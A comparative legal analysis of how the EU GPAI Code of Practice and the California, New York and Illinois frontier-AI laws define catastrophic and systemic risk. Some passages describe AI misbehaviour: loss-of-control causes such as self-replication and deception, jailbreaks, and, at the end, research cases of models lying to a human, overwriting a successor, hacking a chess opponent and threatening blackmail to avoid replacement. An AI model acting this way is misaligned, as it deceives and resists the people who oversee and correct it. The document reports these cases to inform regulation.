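# Harm lists and severity thresholds in the EU AI Code of Practice, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

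## The three texts and the terms needed to compare them

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) are rules for the companies that build the most capable AI models. Under each, a developer has to assess whether its model could contribute to very large-scale harm, take measures against that harm, and report its findings. Each text therefore needs to define those harms. The EU term is "systemic risk" and the state laws use "catastrophic risk", and the two terms do not cover the same set of harms.

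The difference matters because developers are legally required to assess only the harms that the definition covers. They can assess other harms voluntarily, but they can stop at any time. It may be that no one, inside or outside the company, has a duty to examine those other harms.

### Terms

A *harm pathway* is a sequence of events by which an AI model contributes to a serious harm. For example, a model helps a small group make a pathogen, the group releases it, and people die. An *assessor* is a person, team or body with a duty to examine a given harm pathway, such as a biosecurity team that must test whether each new model can help people make pathogens. An academic who runs the same test without a duty to do so is not an assessor. If a text gives no one the duty to examine a harm pathway, the pathway is *unassessed* under that text, even if someone examines it anyway.

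A *severity threshold* is the amount of harm that a definition requires. If the threshold is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, an accident with 40 casualties falls below it. A *conduct test* requires a particular kind of model behaviour, such as evading the developer's control. The state laws have three, and an incident must meet one of them as well as the severity threshold. If a medical chatbot recommended the same wrong dose to a hospital's patients and 60 of them died, the deaths would exceed the threshold, but giving bad medical advice is none of the three kinds of behaviour. A *catch-all clause* extends a list to unlisted harms of comparable kind or severity, as "or any other weapon capable of similar loss of life" would at the end of a list of chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

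The EU Code combines a required list of risks with an open duty. Every developer that signs must assess four risks (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber offence; harmful manipulation) and must also look for other systemic risks. The state definitions combine a severity threshold with a closed list of conduct, and a harm has to satisfy both. The usual contrast between an EU list and "severity-based" American laws therefore leaves out the EU's open duty and the states' list of conduct. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) describes the state definitions as setting high thresholds and "also" including model behaviours such as evading control, which a reader could take to mean that the behaviours widen the definition. In the statutes they narrow it, because the definition does not apply, however many people die, unless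 the model did one of the listed things.

### The EU: a binding Act and a voluntary Code

The binding law in the EU is the AI Act, whose Article 55 applies to providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, the EU category for the most capable general-purpose models. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, puts the current cut-off for this category at 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) in training. It summarises the article as four duties: evaluate the models, assess and mitigate possible systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and secure the models against digital and physical attack. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025. Article 55 does not list the systemic risks, so a provider relying on the article alone would have to decide which ones to assess.

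Independent experts drafted the EU AI Code of Practice, and the European Commission published it on 10 July 2025. According to the Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance with the AI Act. Of its three chapters (transparency, copyright, safety and security), only the Safety and Security chapter deals with systemic risk. A signatory of that chapter commits to a *framework*, a document setting out how a developer assesses and reduces severe risks. It also commits to sending the AI Office, the Commission's supervisor for these models, a *Model Report* on each model's systemic risks before the model goes on the market.

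Signing the Code gives a company less legal protection than some commentary suggests. According to the Code's objectives, as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance" with the Act. CSET, by contrast, wrote of a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators would treat adherence as compliance. The European Commission (2025) offered to focus enforcement on whether signatories keep to the Code and to reduce their paperwork. A company that refuses to sign still has all four Article 55 duties and must show compliance some other way.

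About 26 companies signed the Code at the start, according to a Euronews report of 1 August 2025 (Kroet, 2025). By September 2026 the Commission's page listed 21 signatories to the whole Code. The best known are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI; the others are AI Studio Delta, Aleph Alpha, Almawave, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Cohere, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, LINAGORA, Open Hippo, Pleias, ServiceNow and WRITER. Fewer companies than this are assessing systemic risks, because the Safety and Security chapter applies only to the few that make models above the cut-off.

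xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright obligations. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign the Code, and it is not on the list of signatories. Neither are the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba. If any of these three companies puts a model above the cut-off on the EU market, it must comply with Article 55 but is not bound by the Code's list of four risks.

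### California, New York and Illinois

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It is the milder successor to SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024 and Newsom vetoed, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), applies to *frontier models*, which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning. That threshold is ten times the EU's, so a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations falls under Article 55 but under neither state law.

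SB 53 also bases developers' duties on their revenue. Every company that trains a frontier model must publish a short transparency report with each release (release date, languages, intended uses and the like) and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. A "large frontier developer", one that together with its affiliates took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year, must also write, publish and follow a framework for catastrophic risk, summarise its assessments in the transparency report, and send the Office a summary of any assessment of risks from its own internal use of its models, normally every three months. A frontier developer below that revenue threshold does not have to assess catastrophic risk under SB 53, but it may not make materially false statements about it. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

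Much commentary on New York's RAISE Act describes a version that the legislature has since repealed. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on 19 December 2025 after negotiating changes with lawmakers, and signed the amendment containing those changes on 27 March 2026. According to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, the original banned a developer from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", meaning death or serious injury to 100 or more people or at least $1 billion in damage.

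The amendment in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* replaced that article with a new one that omits the ban. The threshold is now more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* adds that the amendment cut the maximum penalties to a tenth. A first violation now costs at most $1 million instead of $10 million, and each later one at most $3 million instead of $30 million. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

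Side by side, the California and New York definitions of catastrophic risk match word for word, except that New York spells out its numbers. The duties around them differ somewhat:

- New York developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, against 15 days in California.
- The New York law covers only models that someone develops, deploys or operates at least partly in the state, and it exempts academic research at accredited universities there. SB 53 has neither limit.
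- New York creates a dedicated office in its Department of Financial Services with power to write further reporting rules.
- Morrison Foerster calls the two framework duties identical, but New York developers must describe "in detail" how they "handle" each item, while Californian ones describe how they "approach" it.

That last difference may come to nothing. It would matter if a regulator had to decide whether a vague framework complies.

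Illinois followed with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, report the same 50-person and $1 billion thresholds and the same three kinds of model conduct. (They also list a 100-person threshold and a $100 million minimum compute cost for New York, but both belong to the repealed version.) Illinois adds an annual audit by an independent third party. The audit checks the developer's compliance with the Act, so it presumably goes no further than the Act's definition of catastrophic risk.

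| Text | Who it binds | Applies from | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk (above 10^25 operations) | 2 August 2025; enforceable since 2 August 2026 | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU Code, Safety and Security chapter | Signatories that make such models | Published 10 July 2025 | None of its own |
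| SB 53 (California) | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; framework duties only above $500 million revenue | 1 January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act (New York) | As in California, for models with a link to New York | 1 January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | As in California | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million |

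### The position in early December 2026

As far as published reports show, the wording of the EU Code has not changed since July 2025. The EU's "Digital Omnibus" of July 2026 postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk AI systems, a separate category, but gave providers of general-purpose models no such delay (Legal 500, *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, 2026). On 28 October, the EU's Publications Office issued the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a study of the Code's Commitment 8, which covers who inside a company oversees, owns, monitors and checks systemic risk. The study interprets the commitment and offers a checklist, but does not amend the Code.

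Enforcement has moved faster. The Commission's power to fine model providers began on 2 August 2026, and the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information later that month. The requests went out on 24 August according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or on 29 August according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026). Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU, writes that providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions on Article 55. If the answers are inadequate, the Office can evaluate a model itself.

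In November the Commission went back to OpenAI and Anthropic to ask how many recent safety incidents there had been, where they affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment afterwards (Uuk 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Uuk also summarises an open letter in which civil society groups, members of the European Parliament and researchers complain that the most demanding obligations rest on providers' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations.

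In the United States, no federal statute displaces the state laws. Congress came closest in 2025 with a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in a budget bill, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. President Trump's Executive Order 14365 of 11 December 2025 then set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws and cut off some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" ones. A White House legislative framework followed in March 2026, and in July the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a proposed policy statement under which federal rules would override some state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out that none of these is a statute. The most prominent lawsuits, by xAI and the Justice Department, concerned Colorado's AI Act, a different kind of law, and Colorado rewrote it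 before any court ruled. On 2 December, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) still reported that there was no comprehensive federal legislation.

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on 23 July 2026. Like the state laws, it covers developers of models above 10^26 operations. Section 9(b) would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning incident reporting, outside audits or risk disclosure, which cover nearly everything SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law do. The phrase alone does not make clear whether the bill would spare state laws already enacted.

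Democrats have since won both chambers of Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan is reworking the bill, possibly without Obernolte, to override only less stringent state laws. She had not released the full revised text by 29 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

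State officials have not pushed very hard to keep authority over catastrophic risk. When the National Governors Association asked Congress on 22 November to preserve state authority, it proposed that Washington oversee risks of national and international scope, according to PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*. Most catastrophic risks fit that description. The frontier-model laws are probably more exposed to a federal override than state rules on consumer protection or children. Under Trahan's version, however, they would remain in force wherever they protect more than the federal law, and somebody would have to decide whether a state's definition of catastrophic risk meets that test.

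## Reading the EU Code: four required risks and a duty to look for others

Measure 2.1 of the Code's Safety and Security chapter determines which risks a signatory has to assess. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the measure and its appendices. Point 1 gives the signatory an open-ended duty to list the risks its model might pose, analyse them, and decide which are systemic. Point 2 requires the signatory to identify the four specified systemic risks in Appendix 1.4. The rest of the assessment (scenarios, tests, a decision on whether the risk is acceptable) covers only risks identified under one of these points.

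### The four specified risks

Appendix 1.4 classifies the four specified risks as systemic, and signatories have no say in this. A signatory that thinks its model is harmless must still identify and analyse all four, although a recital lets it adjust the detail of its work to the size of the risk. It can argue only about whether a particular harm pathway falls under one of the four entries.

The entry on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks covers models that enable attacks or accidents. In an attack, the model might help people make a weapon they could not otherwise have made, or it might increase the damage that a capable group could do. The entry extends from design and acquisition to release and use, and it includes dangerous materials as well as finished weapons. Because it includes accidents, it also covers cases where nobody means harm, such as a pathogen escaping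 from a legitimate laboratory that followed a model's faulty protocol.

Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model. The entry lists possible causes, including deception, self-replication, power-seeking and a model's resistance to having its goals changed. It doesn't require any particular damage, so it covers an AI agent that copies itself to outside servers and keeps running after its operators try to stop it, even if it breaks nothing there.

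Cyber offence covers only large-scale, sophisticated attacks, for example on critical infrastructure. A model can contribute by finding vulnerabilities, writing code that exploits them, or running many attacks at once. Helping one fraudster write a convincing email to one company probably falls outside this category.

Harmful manipulation is the "strategic distortion" of what people believe or do. It has to target large populations or decision-makers in high-stakes positions, and it works through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting, particularly in long conversations or where people cannot reasonably detect the influence. A covert campaign to swing an election is a clear case, but a model that misleads millions of users by mistake probably falls outside the definition because nobody is pursuing a strategy.

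None of the four entries has a severity threshold, so a signatory cannot exclude a pathway by showing that it would kill too few people. Under the Code's glossary, anything an entry "includes" is only a minimum. For CBRN and cyber offence, a signatory must therefore examine whether a model lowers the barriers for malicious actors, but other contributions to the risk can count too.

### The open identification duty, step by step

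Point 1 has three steps. At step (a), the signatory compiles a list of risks that could come from its model and could be systemic. It starts from the five types of risk in Appendix 1.1, which concern public health, public security, safety, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The appendix adds examples that signatories "will draw upon", and they range widely:

- major accidents and harm to critical sectors or infrastructure
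- public mental health, the environment and "non-human welfare"
- discrimination, loss of privacy and limits on freedom of expression
- harm to economic security or democratic processes, and concentration of power
- illegal, hateful or false content, including child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images

When compiling this list, a signatory must take into account general evidence, such as research literature and incident databases, and what it knows about its own and similar models, including serious incidents and near misses. It must also consider relevant information from the AI Office, from the Scientific Panel of Independent Experts, and from initiatives that the Office has endorsed for the purpose. The Code does not require every example to appear on the list, but a signatory that leaves one out needs grounds for thinking that its model could not pose the risk or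 that the risk could not be systemic, which is hard to show before any analysis.

In step (b), the signatory analyses the nature and sources of each risk on the list. The risk's nature includes how quickly it could materialise, whether anyone could reverse the damage, and whether a few people could cause a great deal of it. As sources, Appendix 1.3 lists 14 model capabilities, 10 propensities (tendencies such as discriminatory bias) and 13 other factors, such as access to tools and the number of users.

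At step (c), the signatory decides which of the analysed risks are systemic. It can remove a risk here.

### The filter at the last step

Appendix 1.2.1 lists three "essential characteristics" of a systemic risk: it is specific to high-impact capabilities, it has a significant impact on the Union market, and this impact can spread at scale across the value chain, that is, through the companies that build products on the model to their customers. A signatory that finds any of the three missing can conclude that the risk is not systemic.

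All three conditions come from Article 3(65) of the AI Act, which defines systemic risk. The market condition covers more than commercial effects, since the impact can be significant because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society. Spread across the value chain is usually easy to show for a model that many other companies use. Most disputes will probably be about the capability condition. Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities shown by the most advanced general-purpose models.

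On a narrow reading, a risk is "specific" to such capabilities only if less capable models do not pose it. A risk would then stop being specific once ordinary models gained the capability it depends on. This does not affect the four specified risks, because signatories never apply this test to them.

Recital 110 of the Act fits the narrow reading badly. Its examples of possible systemic risks include harmful bias and discrimination, disinformation and harm to privacy, all of which much weaker models can cause. Recitals help interpret an EU law but cannot override its articles, so this one does not settle the matter. A compromise would treat a risk as specific when the most advanced capabilities make it considerably more likely or more severe. But Appendix 1.2.2 lists "capability-dependent", meaning that the risk increases with model capabilities, as only a contributing characteristic, which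 suggests that the essential condition requires something more.

Under one of the Code's recitals, signatories should resolve doubtful cases by interpreting Appendix 1 in good faith, in light of the probability and severity of the harm and of Article 3(65). Probability and severity are reasons to keep a serious risk, but the reference to Article 3(65) reintroduces the capability condition. The recital rules out excluding a risk on a pretext, but it doesn't define "specific" for signatories acting in good faith. Another recital invokes the precautionary principle where scientific data are poor, and calls for signatories to extrapolate from current adoption rates when they identify risks.

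A signatory's decision under the Code does not bind the AI Office either. If the Office reads Article 3(65) more broadly than the signatory did, it can treat the omission as a breach of Article 55.

### How strictly each kind of risk has to be judged

A risk that passes the filter receives almost the same treatment as a specified one. Measure 2.2 requires the signatory to develop scenarios for it, in appropriate number and detail. The signatory then tests the model, estimates the probability and severity of the harm, and normally brings in external evaluators. Under Measure 4.2, it may proceed with the model only if it determines that the risks are acceptable. Otherwise it must take the necessary steps, which can mean restricting or recalling the model. It must also add safeguards and repeat the identification and analysis.

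Specified risks and other risks differ in how a signatory decides what is acceptable. For each specified risk, Measure 4.1 requires measurable risk tiers defined in terms of model capabilities, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. A CBRN tier might be the ability to guide a novice through a laboratory procedure at which novices normally fail. For any other risk, the signatory may use "other appropriate" criteria if tiers are unsuitable, but it must still justify those criteria and add a safety margin.

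That flexibility makes sense for harms such as loss of privacy, which do not increase in neat steps as models improve. But it makes the signatory's judgement harder to check, because the alternative criteria do not have to be measurable. It also removes the forecast in Measure 1.1, which requires signatories to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier reached so far, but only for risks that have tiers. According to *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss, the final Code contains less detail than the drafts on what a framework should include, so signatories have few other instructions.

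### A worked example: public mental health

Suppose a signatory offers a chatbot, running on its newest model, to several million people in the EU. Some users with depression or delusions talk to it for hours every day. The model tends to agree with whatever they tell it, and over several months some of them get worse and a few attempt suicide.

The signatory would first ask whether this is harmful manipulation, since that entry covers influence through long conversations. But a model that agrees too readily is not obviously pursuing a strategy or targeting anyone, so the signatory could reasonably place the pathway outside Appendix 1.4. It would then consider the pathway under the duty to look for other risks.

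The signatory would struggle to keep the risk off the list at step (a). Public mental health is one of the examples in Appendix 1.1. The signatory probably also has its own evidence, because Measure 9.3 requires it to tell the AI Office within 10 days of learning that its model led to a death, and within 15 days for serious harm to a person's mental health. Step (a) requires it to take such incidents into account.

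Step (b) gives mixed results. The harm clearly grows with the number of users, and a death is irreversible, but the damage builds up slowly and one incident does not set off others. It is uncertain whether the harm grows with capability, because a better model may be more persuasive and remember more about the user, but may also recognise a crisis sooner. Several of the risk sources in Appendix 1.3 apply, including the capability to persuade and the vulnerability of the people around the model.

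At step (c), the signatory could lawfully drop the risk. The market condition is probably met, given the effect on public health and the millions of users. The condition on spread across the value chain is probably met too, because companies that build companion apps on the model would pass its behaviour on to their own customers. But the signatory could argue that the harm is not specific to high-impact capabilities, since a much weaker chatbot that agreed with everything could do the same damage. If its analysis supports that conclusion and it reasons in good faith, the Code requires no scenarios, tests or limit on the harm, and the pathway is unassessed for that model from then on.

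A signatory must therefore report serious mental harm to a single user within 15 days, but it may decide that the same harm across a population is not a systemic risk.

The signatory could hardly claim that any chatbot could cause the harm if its own data showed that users deteriorated mainly with features that only the most advanced models have, such as detailed memory combined with strong persuasion. It also cannot drop the risk merely because nobody has a good test for it. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published in December 2024, counted toward including a risk that providers could assess it and that someone had shown how. The final Appendix 1.2 contains neither consideration.

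The signatory must also keep a record of the key decisions in its assessment and show it to the AI Office on request (Measure 10.1). The decision covers only one model, so the signatory must repeat the process before putting a new model on the market, though it need not redo work that is still appropriate. It must again draw on examples that include public mental health.

If the signatory kept the risk, it would have to do much more. It might simulate long conversations with users in crisis and have clinicians rate the replies. Capability tiers would fit poorly because the danger comes from the model's tendency to agree with users, not from a skill, so the signatory could set a maximum rate of harmful replies instead. A model that exceeded the maximum could not go on the market until the signatory had reduced the risk.

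### How the list changed between drafts

The drafters published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025 before the final text of 10 July 2025, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #26* (2025). The number of risks that every signatory had to assess fell from six to four. The account of the March draft's optional risks comes from a critic, the digital-rights organisation CDT, in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025).

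| Version | Required risks | Other risks |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Cyber offence; CBRN; loss of control; automated AI research and development; persuasion and manipulation; large-scale illegal discrimination | Signatories "may" identify more |
| December 2024 | Cyber offence; CBRN; loss of human oversight; large-scale harmful manipulation; large-scale illegal discrimination | Signatories commit to considering further risks, including those to fundamental rights |
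| March 2025 | Discrimination no longer required | Optional list that includes discrimination and privacy |
| July 2025 | CBRN; loss of control; cyber offence; harmful manipulation | Signatories must draw on the examples in Appendix 1.1, then apply the filter |

The December draft moved automated AI research into loss of human oversight. The discrimination entry narrowed to exclude intentional misuse of a model. Cyber offence first covered any risk from finding or exploiting vulnerabilities, but the final wording covers only large-scale, sophisticated attacks. The CBRN entry broadened from weapons attacks alone to attacks and accidents.

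In the same draft, the AI Office added a note suggesting that the list might belong in the Office's own guidelines, because "systemic risk" has to mean the same thing for all providers, including those that do not sign the Code. The list stayed in the Code, so it binds only signatories.

The dispute came with the March draft, the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), whose Commitment II.3 had signatories "selecting" the risks significant enough to warrant further assessment. According to CDT, signatories were to select a risk beyond the required ones only if it was specific to high-impact capabilities. *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), an open letter signed by groups including the Ada Lovelace Institute, ARTICLE 19 and the 5Rights Foundation, objected that child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images had also become optional. CAIDP, a policy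 centre that took part in the drafting, made the same complaint about fundamental rights. Reporters Without Borders left the process on 2 April, and Agence Europe's *Reporters Without Borders pulls out of European 'AI Code of Practice' negotiations* quotes its complaint about the industry's "overwhelming influence".

The industry also put pressure on the drafters. Several large providers had said that they would not sign the version before the March draft, according to Slaughter and May's *AI Act's new GPAI Code out finally*. One argument for the change was that companies could comply more easily if the Code resembled the safety frameworks that many of them already used. According to the open letter, however, all but one of those frameworks failed to deal meaningfully with human rights or child sexual abuse content. That is a fair answer if the Code is meant to make companies assess risks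 they would otherwise ignore.

The drafters also argued that other laws dealt better with these risks, including the AI Act's rules for AI systems (the products built on models), data protection law and the Digital Services Act. CDT went through those laws and found gaps in each:

- A product built on a systemic-risk model can fall outside the Act's risk categories altogether, and then its provider has no duty to assess anything.
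- Where a product is high-risk, its provider has to manage only the risks that it can reasonably reduce through the product's design or by supplying technical information. A bias that comes from the underlying model may not be one of them.
- The Digital Services Act requires risk assessments only from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

This is the critics' best argument, because it identifies harm pathways that would have no assessor under any of the laws.

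Their argument about the legal definition was weaker. The drafters held that a systemic risk must arise from high-impact capabilities. The open letter replied that Article 51 also classifies a model as having systemic risk because of its impact. It cited a letter in which the lawmakers who had negotiated the Act said that systemic risks did not need to be narrowed further by severity. But Article 51 classifies models, while Article 3(65) defines the risk itself as "specific to the high-impact capabilities". CDT cited research in which larger models understood African American English better but were more prejudiced against its speakers. This shows that some discrimination gets worse with scale, but not that it is specific to the most advanced models.

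The final text gave the critics part of what they wanted. Discrimination did not return to the required list, and the capability condition stayed. However, discrimination, privacy and abusive imagery moved from the optional list to the examples that signatories "will draw upon", and the wording changed from "selecting" risks to "identifying" them. *The EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a response by the human rights group WITNESS, described some of the changes as an important answer to civil society's calls.

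When the Commission published the Code, the chairs and vice-chairs who drafted the chapter defended that condition as the "core component" of the Act's definition, in a statement that the Future of Life Institute reproduces. They asked the Commission to state in its enforcement priorities that the obligations apply only to risks specific to the frontier of capabilities. If the Commission did so, a signatory that dropped public mental health or discrimination at step (c) would run little risk of a penalty.

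## Reading the California and New York definitions: a severity threshold and three kinds of model conduct

The California and New York laws require large frontier developers to assess only "catastrophic risk", and neither has a counterpart to the Code's open-ended duty to identify risks. Developers therefore do not have to assess a harm pathway that falls outside the definition of catastrophic risk. The definition is one sentence followed by three exclusions. Its wording is the same in AGORA's copy of SB 53 and the New York State Senate's copy of the amended RAISE Act, so the same reading applies to both.

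### The definition as a formula

Catastrophic risk = F ∧ M ∧ C ∧ (H ∨ P) ∧ S ∧ (W ∨ U ∨ E) ∧ ¬X

The sign ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or" and ¬ means "not". The letters stand for these conditions:

| Letter | Condition |
|---|---|
| F | The risk is foreseeable |
| M | The risk is material |
| C | The developer's development, storage, use or deployment of the model would contribute materially to the harm |
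| H | More than 50 people would die or suffer serious injury |
| P | More than $1 billion of property damage or loss would follow |
| S | The harm would arise from a single incident |
| W | In that incident, the model gives expert-level help with a CBRN weapon |
| U | In that incident, the model carries out a cyberattack or a listed crime without meaningful human oversight |
| E | In that incident, the model evades the control of its developer or user |
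| X | The risk comes from an excluded source |

The risk has to be foreseeable and material, and the developer's handling of the model has to contribute materially to the harm. The harm has to exceed one of the two severity thresholds in a single incident in which the model does at least one of three things. The risk must not come from an excluded source.

A risk falls outside the definition if it misses either the severity threshold or all three kinds of conduct. The medical chatbot in the first section falls outside because none of W, U or E is true. If a model escaped its developer's control and killed 12 people without much damage to property, E would be true but H and P would both be false.

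### Foreseeable, material, and a contribution by the developer

Neither law defines "foreseeable" or "material", and neither sets a probability threshold. This matters most for rare disasters. A developer that put the chance of its model enabling a pandemic at 1 in 10,000 a year could call the risk immaterial because it is improbable, or material because a pandemic could kill millions. Another bill in the Illinois General Assembly used "foreseeable and non-trivial risk", which looks like a lower bar because a small chance of a pandemic is easier to defend as immaterial than as trivial.

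The developer makes this judgement first because its own framework sets the thresholds. But those thresholds must identify capabilities that "could pose" a catastrophic risk, so a developer should test for the capability before dismissing the risk.

The developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of the model must contribute materially to the harm, but it doesn't have to be the main cause. "Storage" covers some cases of theft. If thieves copied a badly guarded model and built a weapon with its help, the developer's storage of the model would have contributed to any resulting deaths. "Use" covers harm from an unreleased model that the company runs internally.

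### How much harm, and in how many incidents

The casualty threshold is 51 people. Deaths and serious injuries presumably count together, so 30 deaths and 21 serious injuries would meet it. Neither law defines "serious injury". Both use "bodily injury" and "serious physical injury" in their incident-reporting rules, so "serious injury" without "bodily" or "physical" may also cover psychiatric injury, although a court could equally attribute the difference to loose drafting.

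When measuring damage, "property" means tangible or intangible property, which covers stolen money and trade secrets as well as buildings. Lost equity value does not count. This rule is in section 1423 in New York and section 22757.16 in California, and SB 53 repeats it for its whistleblower rules in section 1107.2 of the Labor Code. The wording is the same except that New York uses "shall not count" and California uses "does not count". If a cyberattack destroyed $300 million of a company's equipment and its share price then fell by $5 billion, only the $300 million would count. Without the rule, a fall in share price after an incident could meet the threshold by itself.

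The rule mentions only equity, so a fall in the value of bonds might still count. Lost sales may not count, because a sale that never happened is not obviously property.

"Single incident" is not defined either. A pandemic that starts with one release is presumably one incident, even if the deaths take a year. Slow or scattered harm is harder to treat as a single incident, and the mental-health example in the previous section would almost certainly fail this condition. If an AI agent stole $2,000 from each of 600,000 bank accounts over eight months, a total of $1.2 billion, the thefts could count as one incident because one model carried out one plan. But an earlier draft of SB 53 also covered a "scheme, or course of conduct", and a court would probably treat the deletion of those words as deliberate.

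California's act includes a clause that courts should construe it liberally to achieve its purposes, which favours the wider reading. New York's act has no such clause, but the argument from deletion is weaker there because the original New York bill never mentioned schemes.

### Expert-level help with a weapon

The weapon test has no condition about human oversight, unlike the test for cyberattacks and crimes. A model can meet it even if people plan and direct the whole attack, as long as the model gives expert-level help in creating or releasing the weapon.

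In its analysis *SB 53* (11 September 2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection compared a frontier model with a search engine. The search engine might lead someone to information about the deadliest pathogens, but the model can combine that information and guide the person through making a new one.

"Expert-level" could describe the quality of the help (what an expert would say) or its effect (what a novice can then do). A developer would test quality by having specialists grade the model's answers, and effect by giving novices a harmless laboratory task with and without the model. A model could give excellent answers that novices still can't carry out, and the risk would then count only under the first meaning.

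The word "weapon" leaves out accidents. If a model gave a chemical plant a faulty procedure and 80 people died in the resulting chlorine leak, nobody would have made a weapon. The model would not have evaded anyone's control or committed a listed crime either, so this pathway would go unassessed. The EU Code's CBRN entry does cover accidents. The weapon category also leaves out conventional explosives and help below expert level, even if thousands of attackers receive that help. It is unclear whether help with choosing a target or avoiding the police counts, because the test refers only to "creation or release".

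### A cyberattack or crime without human oversight

The second conduct test covers a cyberattack by the model, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. In either case the model has to act with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision".

This leaves out most of what people usually mean by criminal misuse. A gang might use a model to find a flaw in hospital software, write the exploit and draft the ransom notes, while its members run the operation and decide when to strike. If 70 patients died, the harm would exceed the threshold, but the attack would fail the test because the gang supervised the model. The wording doesn't specify whose oversight counts, and a criminal's seems to count as much as the developer's. The case that a developer has to assess an attack therefore gets weaker as the attacker directs the model more closely.

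Much depends on the word "meaningful". If the gang typed one instruction and left the model running for a week, the instruction might count as a meaningful human intervention, or only as the start of conduct that nobody supervised. The second reading fits the committee's explanation better, because the committee described the new danger as models that operate with "minimal or no human prompting". A typical case will probably lie in between, with an attacker who checks in every few hours.

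Neither law defines "cyberattack", and the short list of crimes omits arson, kidnapping and manslaughter. Omitting manslaughter matters because many harms by an autonomous system would be unintended. For example, an agent managing a building might switch off the fire alarms to save power, and 55 people might die. A human who did the same might be guilty of manslaughter but probably not of murder, which usually depends on what the killer intended or knowingly risked. Neither law explains how to judge that for a model.

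New York's list takes the word "theft" from California's, but New York's criminal code calls stealing "larceny" and has no general crime named theft. A court would surely treat larceny as theft, so this probably has no effect.

### How far "evading control" reaches

The third conduct test covers a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user." The self-copying agent in the previous section clearly meets this test. Whether other cases meet it depends on what counts as control.

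On the widest reading, a model evades control whenever it does something that its developer or its user has forbidden. Because of the "or", a model that helped a criminal with an attack after a jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model past its safeguards) would have evaded its developer's control even though it obeyed its user. Every successful jailbreak would meet the test, and so would the hospital attack above.

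That result is a reason to reject the widest reading. The legislature covered cyberattacks only where human oversight is absent, and this condition would exclude very little if every attack that got round the developer's safeguards counted as evasion. The grammar also favours a narrower meaning, because the model has to do the evading, and in a jailbreak the user gets round the safeguards.

The committee's examples are a less certain guide. Under "loss of control" it described a boat-racing program that scored more points by driving in circles than by finishing the race. It then turned to cases "beyond malfunctions", all from research settings, in which models had tried to evade oversight:

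- GPT-4 tried to hire a person to solve a puzzle that blocks bots from a website, and claimed to have impaired vision.
- A model due for replacement inserted its own code where the new version was to go.
- Models that were losing at chess tried to hack their opponent.
- Claude 4 indicated that it would blackmail an engineer who was about to replace it.

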